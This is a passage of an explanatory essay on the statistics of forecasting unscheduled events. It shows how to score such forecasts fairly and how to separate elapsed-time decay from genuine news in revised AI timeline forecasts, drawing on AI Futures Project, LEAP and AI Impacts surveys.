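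Users find the repair confusing because a correct forecast earns only a small score if the question resolves early. Metaculus seems to have used the repair since 2016, when its *New scoring system* announced a fix for early resolutions. The averaging flaw therefore probably explains little of the gap that Hoga and Lehmann found on Metaculus. The repair does not change when forecasters receive their points, so it does not address impatience.

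### Adjusting stale forecasts

Forecasts that are never updated can also keep a crowd's average too high, as Scott Alexander first suspected in the Kyiv case. *Temporal Perceptions and Heuristic Adjustments In Short-term Forecasts*, a 2014 conference paper by Irvine and Regan, describes forecasts collected by their team, another entrant in the same intelligence tournaments. Their system had about 1,000 active participants, very few of whom ever updated. On a question about whether Myanmar would release at least 100 more political prisoners by 1 April 2012, the average forecast levelled off as people stopped returning, even though the deadline was getting closer.

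Irvine and Regan automatically lowered each old forecast until the forecaster returned. Their exponential method follows the constant-hazard curve described earlier, while their linear method subtracts the same number of points each day and reaches zero at the deadline.

One example of the problem is a four-hour whale-watching cruise that advertises a 90% chance of seeing a whale. After three hours without one, the exponential method gives 44% for the last hour and the linear method gives 22.5%. If whales are equally likely to appear at any time, 44% is correct. Using the linear method repeats the mistake of the students who kept the chance per drawer fixed in the desk problem.

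Across 33 suitable questions, both methods generally improved on the plain average, and the linear method did slightly better than the other when the event didn't happen. On the three questions where the event did happen, both methods did much worse than the plain average, and the linear method did worst.

These results are weak evidence that the adjustments were the right size. When 30 of 33 events don't happen, almost any method that pushes forecasts towards zero will look good. A fairer comparison would have included a method that lowered every forecast by the same proportion regardless of the time left. Prediction markets' accuracy figures have a similar weakness. Fan and colleagues report that Polymarket claimed 90.4% accuracy one month before resolution, counting a price as correct if it was on the right side of 0.5. But 74% of its yes-or-no markets resolved "no", so always predicting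 "no" would have scored 74%.

### Questions that resolve surprisingly early

Checking calibration before all the deadlines have passed creates a different error, caused by the choice of data rather than by the forecasters. Suppose the invented forecaster gives 60% by the end of 2034 to each of 100 independent breakthroughs, and is right about all the probabilities. By the end of 2027, about ten will have happened and 90 will still be open. An analyst who counts only the resolved questions will see that all ten happened and conclude that 60% was far too low.

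Lehmann (2025), in *Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events*, simulated 100,000 events with a forecaster who knew the exact probability of each. When the analysis included questions that had resolved before their deadlines while similar ones remained open, even this forecaster's probabilities appeared too low. The apparent error disappeared only once every deadline had passed.

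A few questions that resolve before their deadlines can skew a real dataset. Lehmann's August 2024 set of 2,018 resolved Metaculus questions included 35 whose deadlines had not yet passed. One asked whether the Taliban would capture the presidential palace in Kabul by September 2026, which they did in 2021. Including those 35 questions raised the frequency of events relative to the forecasts by 1.47 percentage points. This makes forecasts look too low, while impatience and slow updating make them too high, so keeping such questions in the analysis could hide a real bias.

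Scorers can avoid this distortion by choosing questions by their planned deadline and leaving out any whose deadline has not passed, even if the answer is known. Metaculus corrects its public track record for this, and Hoga and Lehmann also left such questions out. This method discards data and sometimes requires a very long wait. For example, in 2008 the US Geological Survey published 30-year earthquake forecasts for California. In 2019 earthquakes of up to magnitude 7.1 struck an area where the agency had forecast less than a 10% chance of an earthquake above 6.7. Lehmann argues that these forecasts can't be properly evaluated until 2038, unless one adds an assumption such as a constant yearly risk.

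Sorting questions by how long the event took reintroduces the error. Events that happened within a few months disproportionately came sooner than expected, so even perfect forecasts will look too low for that group. For this reason, Hoga and Lehmann could not simply compare quick and slow events to see whether impatience has a larger effect over longer periods.

### Scoring forecasts before the event has happened

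If forecasters give a whole cumulative curve, an analyst can score the part that has already been tested. At the end of 2029, the invented forecaster's probabilities for 2027–2029 have met their outcome, whether or not the breakthrough has come. Taggart and colleagues set out how to do this fairly for a fixed cut-off date τ. If the event happened at time t, or has not happened yet, the score is

the sum over all times s from 0 to τ of (outcome at s − F(s))²,

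where the outcome at s is 1 if the event has happened by then and 0 otherwise. For continuous time, the sum is an integral. This is the CRPS with everything after the cut-off removed, and events that haven't happened still count, as a row of zeros.

They tested it on 10,000 simulated product failures. One forecaster made the best possible use of the available information. Another had the same information but expected failures too early.

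| What the score includes | Ideal forecaster | Forecaster who expects failure too early |
|---|---|---|
| All products, after every one has failed | 0.495 | 0.576 |
| Only products that failed within four months | 0.315 | 0.237 |
| All products, for the first six months only | 0.232 | 0.275 |

Scoring only the products that had already failed ranked the wrong forecaster first, because it rewarded placing probability on early dates and never penalised doing so when a product survived. Including the surviving products and stopping the score at six months restored the correct order.

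The method only works if every forecast in a comparison has the same cut-off, measured from the date of the forecast. The score also doesn't cover dates after the cut-off, so the ranking of imperfect forecasters can change as more time passes. In the same simulation, a well-informed forecaster who expected failures too late scored better than a less informed but unbiased one over six months, but worse over twelve.

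Medians and other percentiles can be scored at a cut-off, but Taggart and colleagues prove that the average expected date cannot. Two forecasters may agree completely about the next ten years but have average dates decades apart because they disagree about what happens afterwards. Ten years of data cannot show which forecaster is right. Survey designers who want to score answers before the end of the century should therefore ask for percentiles or probabilities.

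### Remedies for impatience and their costs

Hoga and Lehmann's preferred remedy is to give out all scores on a fixed date, even if the event happens earlier. An early "yes" then brings no earlier reward, so impatient forecasters have no reason to favour it. But on a question with a 2034 deadline, someone whose forecast came true in 2027 would wait seven years for the points, and the prospect of that wait may discourage careful forecasting. Platforms also can't delay informal rewards, such as the reputation a commentator gains on the day a war they predicted starts.

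Organisers can shorten the average wait by asking about several deadlines and scoring each on its own date. They would score the invented forecaster's 10% at the end of 2027, the 30% at the end of 2029 and the 60% at the end of 2034, even if the breakthrough came in 2028. With enough deadlines, this amounts to scoring the whole curve as time passes. An impatient forecaster may put less effort into the distant dates but gains nothing by misreporting them, because the date of each score no longer depends on the outcome. The drawbacks are that forecasters have more work and keep receiving points for years after everyone knows the answer.

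Platforms could instead increase later rewards to make up for the wait, but they would need to know how impatient each forecaster is. Removing rewards would give forecasters less reason to be accurate, and reputation would still motivate them. Metaculus forecasters mostly compete for points and rank, so any effect of impatience there already comes largely from reputation.

How much to adjust a published forecast, for example from 79% to 70% for an unscheduled event, depends on what causes the error. The adjustment should be largest for distant deadlines if forecasters are impatient, but it should grow as time passes without the event if they update too slowly. The nine-point gap comes from questions that mostly ran for less than a year, so subtracting nine points from a forecast about 2040 would be a guess.

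## Separating elapsed time from a change of view in AI forecasts

A revised forecast usually reflects both elapsed time and a change of view. If the event has not happened since the earlier forecast, that forecast already implied some shift. Anyone who has the earlier cumulative curve can calculate this shift and subtract it to find the change of view. This is especially useful for AI, where some forecasters publish new dates every few months and readers tend to treat each one as a change of mind.

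### Subtracting the time decay

For a deadline D and a new forecast made on date s, the procedure has three steps.

1. Take the earlier cumulative curve, F.
2. Condition it on the event not having happened by s, which turns the forecast for D into (F(D) − F(s)) / (1 − F(s)).
3. Subtract this from the new forecast. The difference is the news update.

Suppose that 2027 passes without the breakthrough and the invented forecaster repeats the old numbers on 1 January 2028.

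| Deadline | Forecast in 2027 | Expected in 2028 | Actual in 2028 | News update | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2029 | 30% | 22.2% | 30% | +7.8 points | 1.5 |
| End of 2034 | 60% | 55.6% | 60% | +4.4 points | 1.2 |

The forecaster seems to have changed nothing, but has become more optimistic about both deadlines. The last column restates the news update using Bayes' rule. A probability of 22.2% means odds of 2 to 7, and 30% means odds of 3 to 7. To justify that change, the forecaster must have learned something in 2027 that was 1.5 times as likely if the breakthrough comes by the end of 2029 as if it doesn't. A forecaster who can't name such evidence has probably forgotten to update for the elapsed time.

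The news update is all the change that remains after removing time decay. It can reflect new evidence, a new model, a corrected mistake, a change of mood or the absence of warning signs. In Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt explains that he had thought unusually fast progress in 2025 quite plausible. When it didn't come, he lowered his probability that AI would fully automate AI research before 2028. He also saw a reason to raise his probability for 2033, because a steady trend is easier to extrapolate, but he thought the reasons to lower it were stronger. The same news can therefore move the probabilities for near and distant deadlines in opposite directions, which a comparison at one deadline would miss.

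### The same calculation for medians

If the event has not happened by s, half of the remaining probability must fall before the new median. The expected new median is therefore the date at which the old curve reached

(1 + F(s)) / 2.

For the invented forecaster, F(s) is 10% at the end of 2027, so the new median should be mid-December 2033, when the old curve reaches 55%. The old median was the start of 2033. If the forecaster repeats "the start of 2033" in January 2028, new information has moved the median about eleven months earlier.

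People often publish only a median, without the rest of the curve. The slippage rule still limits how much later that median should move just because AGI has not yet arrived. If the hazard today is no higher than the hazard at the median date, the median should move later by no more than the time that has passed. Most AI forecasters think AGI is less likely this year than in the year of their median, so the limit usually applies to them.

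### When time explains almost nothing

Let ε be the probability that the old curve gave to the period that has now passed. A forecast of p for a later deadline should then fall by

ε(1 − p) / (1 − ε).

If ε is small, the forecast should fall only slightly. The LEAP experts' answers about AGI implied a hazard of about 1.6% a year up to 2039 and a 40% chance by 2050. A year without AGI should, by itself, lower that 40% to 39%, so someone who rounds to the nearest five percentage points could correctly repeat 40% for two years. The fall is larger if a forecaster gives an event a 20% chance in the first year and a 50% chance by some later deadline. A first year without the event should then, by itself, lower the 50% to 37.5%.

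Time decay therefore explains very little of the revisions in surveys where most people expect AGI to be several decades away. It matters much more for people who think AGI could come within a year or two.

### A test for predictable revision

Forecasters are supposed to respond to news, but a predictable pattern in their updates would be a mistake. An analyst can look for one by averaging the updates over many questions, as long as questions about events that have happened stay in the sample with a new forecast of 100%.

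Suppose the invented forecaster gives the same probabilities to 100 unrelated breakthroughs, and ten of them arrive in 2027, as expected. The table shows the average revision of the forecast for the end of 2029 under three ways of treating the other 90.

| New forecast for the 90 still open | Average revision, open questions only | Average revision, all 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 22.2% (time decay only) | −7.8 points | 0 |
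| 30% (no change) | 0 | +7 points |
| 15% (too large a cut) | −15 points | −6.5 points |

Looking only at the open questions would make the consistent forecaster seem biased and the one who never updated seem steady. The average over all 100 gives the right verdict. It can also be split into two parts:

average revision = [(1 − F(D)) / (1 − F(s))] × (share that happened − F(s)) + share still open × average news update.

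The first part measures whether the near-term probabilities were right, and the second measures whether the updating was. If 20 of the 100 breakthroughs had arrived instead of ten, and the forecaster had followed the decay formula for the rest, the first part would be 7.8 points and the second would be zero, because the error would lie in the original 10%.

A related test uses the size of the revisions. For a consistent forecaster, the expected squared revision equals the expected fall in p(1 − p), a measure of the forecast's uncertainty. The invented forecaster's 30% has an uncertainty of 0.21, which should fall to an average of about 0.156 after a year, so the squared revisions should average about 0.054. A much higher average over many questions would indicate overreaction, even if the upward and downward revisions cancelled out.

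A reader asked the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, whether another year of data should make it more certain about when AI will automate coding. The group replied that on average it should, "or else we're messing something up", but that its uncertainty could easily grow if the expected dates moved later. A consistent forecaster's uncertainty should behave this way, falling on average but not every time.

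Both tests need many independent questions, which are hard to find for AI. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of progress and found that nearly all groups had expected too little, superforecasters most of all. Only the leaders of AI companies tended to be too optimistic. These errors are weaker evidence of bias than their number suggests, because the questions largely depend on how fast AI improved in those 18 months. A forecaster with a sound view of the possible speeds could still have expected too little progress on all of them.

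### The AI Futures Project's move to later dates

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), published in April 2025, describes a scenario in which AI automates AI research in 2027 and becomes far more capable than people by the end of that year. Two of its writers, Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, have kept a dated record of their forecasts, which AI Futures Project published in January 2026 in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. They define AGI as an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

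| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median for AGI | Lifland's median for AGI |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| July–August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

If "2028" means the middle of 2028, Kokotajlo's median moved 29 months later in nine months. Under a constant hazard, nine months without AGI would have moved it nine months later. He thought AGI was much less likely in 2025 than in 2028, so those nine months should have moved it less than that. At least 20 of the 29 months were therefore a change of view. Lifland's median moved about 42 months later, and at least 33 of those months were a change of view.

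Kokotajlo and Lifland gave different reasons for changing their forecasts. Kokotajlo said in November 2025 that events seemed to be moving somewhat more slowly than in the scenario, which is a response to evidence. Lifland changed his forecast in July 2025 partly because of corrections to the group's forecasting model after outsiders found faults in it, and again in November because of early results from its replacement, the AI Futures Model. Correcting a model can change a forecast a great deal even when nothing has happened in the world.

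Neither man simply reports the model's output. In April 2025 the model put the arrival of a superhuman coder, an AI that outperforms the best human programmers, in December 2028 or earlier, depending on the version. Lifland's own median was 2030 because he suspected the model had undiscovered flaws, so he had already allowed for some of the later corrections. Tracking only the model's output would therefore exaggerate how much his view changed.

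### The reported "delay"

Several newspapers covered the new model in January 2026. The Guardian reported in its headline that a leading expert "delays timeline" for AI's possible destruction of humanity. The AI Futures Project objected that some articles implied it had been confident about 2027, and that several compared the year it had previously considered most likely with a new median or with the model's output. Some also mistook the date on the group's website for Kokotajlo's view, although the site was using Lifland's estimates.

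The first comparison matters because the most likely year and the median are different points on a probability distribution. A forecaster who thinks that AGI will probably come soon, but might take decades, has a median later than the most likely year. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* stated in April 2025 that Kokotajlo's most likely year was 2027 and his median was 2028. Comparing that most likely year with his new median gives a delay of about three and a half years, a year more than the real change in his median.

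In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview recorded early that year, Lifland says that the year he and Kokotajlo each considered most likely for AGI had hardly moved and was around 2028 or 2029. He thought Kokotajlo still gave AGI about a 20% chance by the end of 2027. On this account, the peak of the probability curve had moved a little and its tail had grown. The headlines were still right that Kokotajlo expected AGI later than before, and time decay explains less than a third of the change.

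### The 2026 revisions

Within three months of those headlines, the forecast dates began to move the other way. The clearest record of this shift is for the automated coder milestone, which is reached when a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
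| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gives several reasons for the April change, most of them about the "time horizon" measured by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. An AI's time horizon is how long a human expert would take to do the coding tasks that the AI can complete with a given reliability. The group switched to a newer version of METR's data, added three new AI models, and concluded that the horizon was doubling faster than it had thought. Kokotajlo's estimate of the doubling time fell from 5.5 months to 4. After seeing what Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 could do, he also lowered the horizon he thought an automated coder would need, from three years of work to one.

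A rough calculation shows how much each of Kokotajlo's two changes contributed. In April 2026, AI could complete tasks of about 1.5 hours with 80% reliability. At 2,000 working hours a year, a horizon of three years is about 12 doublings away and a horizon of one year about 10.4. Twelve doublings at 5.5 months each take 66 months, and 10.4 at 4 months each take about 42. Of the 24 months saved, the faster doubling accounts for 16 or 18, depending on which change one makes first. (The AI Futures Model has the trend speed up over time, so its own dates are earlier.)

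The faster doubling reflects partly new evidence and partly a change of method, since it came from new AI models, a new version of the data and a fresh look at old results. The lower requirement is mostly a judgement. The effect of elapsed time is easy to separate out, because three months without news should have moved the medians later by up to three months. Kokotajlo's median moved earlier by a year and a half, so his update from news was slightly larger than that.

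By August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) said in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their forecasts had become only slightly shorter. Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder had moved about seven months earlier in four and a half months. Without news, the passage of time would have pushed the median later, so the news moved it earlier by between seven months and a year. The change in a forecaster's view can therefore be larger than the shift in the median.

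The August update also gives 10%, 50% and 90% dates for each forecaster, so readers can calculate the time decay in advance. If there is still no automated coder at a forecaster's 10% date, the median should move to the date where the old curve reached 55%. The last two columns show how far the median would move under two assumptions about the hazard just after the old median.

| Forecaster | 10% date | Median | 90% date | Slip if the hazard stays at its average before the median | Slip if it drops to its average after the median |
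|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 | 2 months | 2 months |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 | 4 months | 16 months |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 | 6 months | 32 months |

Lifland's median could move by between six months and nearly three years without any change of view, because his curve is steep before 2030 and very flat after that. Three percentiles aren't enough to work out how far it would move, but the full curve would be.

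The August update also changed the question. The AI Futures Project decided that all its later forecasts would assume that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, with no deliberate slowdown. Suppose someone gives AGI a 30% chance of arriving by some deadline, after allowing for a 20% chance of a slowdown that would rule it out. The same person should say 30/80, or 37.5%, under the new assumption, without having learned anything. The effect on the published forecasts was probably smaller, since the group says some of its members were already making this assumption.

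### A surprise in November 2026

The largest revision came less than three months later. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, responded to a METR estimate that Anthropic was making AI progress at about twice its historical rate, and that AI was causing perhaps 80% of the acceleration. They calculated that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive of the three, had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November.

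The new forecasts are about when a superhuman AI researcher will arrive, which is roughly when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human team without AI. In August, Kokotajlo gave this a 50% chance of happening before 2029. By November, everyone in the group thought it would probably happen in 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown. They also put the chance of AGI before 2028 at 35–65%.

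Kokotajlo's 20% from early 2026 had the same deadline as the last figure, so the two are comparable. Under a constant hazard, the 20% should have fallen to about 13% by November. If he expected almost all of the risk in 2027, it should have stayed close to 20%. Rising from there to even 35% requires evidence with a likelihood ratio of 2 to 4, and rising to 65% requires 7 to 12. The change in the forecasts' assumptions may explain a little of the increase.

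One of the methods in the November update comes close to a pure evidence update. The AI Futures Model simulates many possible futures with different settings. The group kept the model unchanged but discarded every simulation in which AI was not speeding up progress by about 1.7 times in November 2026. In the remaining simulations, the median arrival date for the superhuman researcher was February 2027. Simpler extrapolations of recent trends gave dates between July 2027 and mid-2028.

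Conditioning on the observation is correct if the model is right. But the simulations that match it come from the few per cent in which AI advances unusually fast, and nobody has been able to check the model for such fast progress. An observation that was so unlikely under the model is also a reason to doubt the model. The group considered several explanations for what went wrong and reached no firm conclusion.

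The update also depends heavily on one estimate with a wide range. METR would not have been surprised by a total acceleration anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. At 1.3, AI's share would be a speed-up of only about 1.2 times, the value the group used for May 2026, and the surprise would mostly disappear.

### Do the revisions come in runs?

If forecasters respond fully to news, one revision should not help predict the direction of the next. Kokotajlo's median for AGI moved earlier four times between 2018 and the end of 2022, then later four times between February 2025 and January 2026. His dates then moved earlier in all three updates of 2026. Lifland's dates moved earlier five times between 2021 and April 2025, then later twice, then earlier three times.

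Each man's median has therefore changed direction only twice, in ten opportunities for Kokotajlo and nine for Lifland. If each move were equally likely to be earlier or later, the chance of so few reversals would be about 5% for Kokotajlo and 9% for Lifland. Slow updating would produce long runs like these. A reader who noticed in August 2025 that both medians were moving later could have guessed that they would do so again.

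This evidence is suggestive but weak. The two men share evidence and a model, so their records are not two independent tests. Some revisions reported the same change of view in stages. For example, Lifland's forecast of 2035 in November 2025 anticipated the results of a model published the following month. Medians also move slightly later with each update because the milestone has not yet occurred. The milestones differ too, since Kokotajlo's 2020 date was for a "point of no return", while several of the 2026 dates are for coding or research.

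The group's other method of tracking progress avoids some of these problems because it doesn't wait for the final event. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared measurable quantities with the scenario's predictions and found progress at about 65% of the predicted pace, which they later raised to about 75%. A simple model in the August update can be checked in the same way. It starts from Kokotajlo's estimate that AI doubles programmers' speed, and assumes that the gain over working without AI (the speed multiple minus one) doubles every five months. It predicts an automated coder when the multiple reaches 20, in May 2028. After three months, the multiple should have risen from 2 to about 2.5. If it had stayed at 2, the predicted date would slip by three months, and that delay would be evidence about AI progress even though it equals the time that passed.

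### LEAP's repeated question

Changes in a survey's average are easier to interpret when the same people answer twice. In the summer of 2025, the LEAP panel forecast how important AI would be by 2040 on statistician Nate Silver's Technological Richter Scale. Level 7 is a technology of the decade (such as credit cards), level 8 of the century (such as electricity), and level 9 of the millennium (such as agriculture). The panel answered again in April and May 2026, and 264 experts and superforecasters took part both times.

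| Group | Average level, 2025 | Average level, 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

The deadline stayed at 2040, so time decay should have lowered these averages slightly. In their latest answers, the experts gave a 70% chance of level 8 or higher, 35% of level 9 or higher and 11% of level 10. If AI had reached none of these levels yet and the hazard of reaching each was constant, nine months would have reduced the three probabilities by about 1.9, 1.4 and 0.5 percentage points, lowering the average by about 0.04 of a level. The experts' news update was therefore about +0.24 instead of +0.20. Elapsed time makes little difference here, and the adjustment is rough because AI won't reach level 8 on a particular day.

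Individual forecasts moved in both directions, which the averages don't show. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, 15% of participants raised their forecast by more than one level, 11% lowered it by more than one, and 74% stayed within one level. Some participants presumably interpreted the same nine months of AI progress differently, but many of the large moves may just be noise from answering a vague question twice. The organisers could measure this noise by repeating the question after a week, when there would be almost no news.

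Superforecasters revised their forecasts about twice as much as experts did, from a lower starting point. This fits Todd's finding that superforecasters had underestimated recent progress the most. The larger revision doesn't show that their 2025 forecasts were careless, because 264 people responding to the same events provide only one test of whether the revision was predictable.

### Comparing surveys of AI researchers

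AI Impacts asked mostly different people nearly identical questions in 2016, 2022 and 2023. The table shows the combined 50% dates from these surveys for machines that outperform humans at every task and in every occupation. Assuming that the hazard was not falling, the continued absence of such machines could have moved the dates later by no more than the time between surveys.

| Milestone and period | Old date | New date | Latest date that time alone explains | News update |
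|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every task, 2016 to 2022 | 2061 | 2060 | 2067 | 1–7 years earlier |
| Every task, 2022 to 2023 | 2060 | 2047 | 2061 | 13–14 years earlier |
| Every occupation, 2016 to 2022 | 2138 | 2164 | 2144 | 20–26 years later |
| Every occupation, 2022 to 2023 | 2164 | 2116 | 2165 | 48–49 years earlier |

For every task, forecasts made in 2016 and 2022 give almost the same date. This still reflects a change of view, because a consistent forecaster who had learned only that six years had passed without the event would have moved the date somewhat later. The passage of time explains none of the larger change between 2022 and 2023, the year after ChatGPT's release.

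The dates for occupations are harder to believe. Between 2016 and 2022 they moved later by two decades more than the passage of time can explain, while the dates for tasks moved earlier. No single piece of news about AI would obviously explain both shifts. The dates for occupations come from a very flat part of the curve, where a difference of a few percentage points between samples can move the 50% date by decades.

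Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Forecasting AI Progress*, avoided the change of sample by resurveying people who had answered the 2016 survey. In 2019, 49 of them forecast again, and their combined 50% date for every task moved from 2062 to 2076. At most three of those 14 years can be time decay. The other 11 or more would be a change of view towards later arrival, whereas the large surveys that followed showed a change towards earlier arrival. However, the shift was not statistically significant, and 49 people are too few to measure a moderate change in opinions that range over centuries.

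### Changes that are neither time nor news

A change in who answers a survey can look like a change of view. In 2016, the 50% date for every task was 74 years away for researchers who had studied in North America and 30 years away for those who had studied in Asia. Suppose the ratio between these waits stayed the same and the share who had studied in Asia rose by 20 percentage points, replacing people who had studied in North America. The typical wait (the geometric mean) would fall by about a sixth, or nearly seven years for a wait of 40 years, although nobody had changed their mind. Analysts can reweight the answers to keep the mix of respondents constant if they have recorded the relevant characteristics.

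The definition of the milestone can also change between forecasts. Lifland's median for a superhuman coder was 2030 in April 2025, and his median for an automated coder was early 2032 in January 2026. The automated coder is the easier milestone, so its median should have been earlier if his view had not changed. His view had therefore moved by more than the two years between the two medians.

Subtracting one median from another doesn't solve this problem. Lifland told AXRP that his medians for the automated coder and AGI were three years apart, but that his median for the time between them was only about 1.25 years. The wait for the coder and the wait from the coder to AGI both have long tails, and adding them moves the median for AGI later by more than the median gap. An analyst who converted an old coder forecast into an AGI forecast by adding 1.25 years would get a date that was too early,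 and would then mistake the difference between that date and a newer AGI forecast for a change of view.

The form of the question can change a forecast as much as several years of news. In 2023, the headline dates for every task differed more between the two forms than between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. AI Impacts used the same mix of forms each time, so this should not distort its trend much, but it would distort a comparison with a survey that used only one form.

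Surveys that return to the same people could remove most of these problems by starting from each person's earlier answers. The organisers would apply the decay formula, show the respondent what last year's forecast now implies, and ask for a new forecast and the reason for any difference. The invented forecaster would see 22.2% for the end of 2029 beside the original 30%, and could say whether anything in 2027 justified going back to 30%. Showing people a number may pull their answers towards it, so the organisers should leave it out for a random half of the group to measure this effect.
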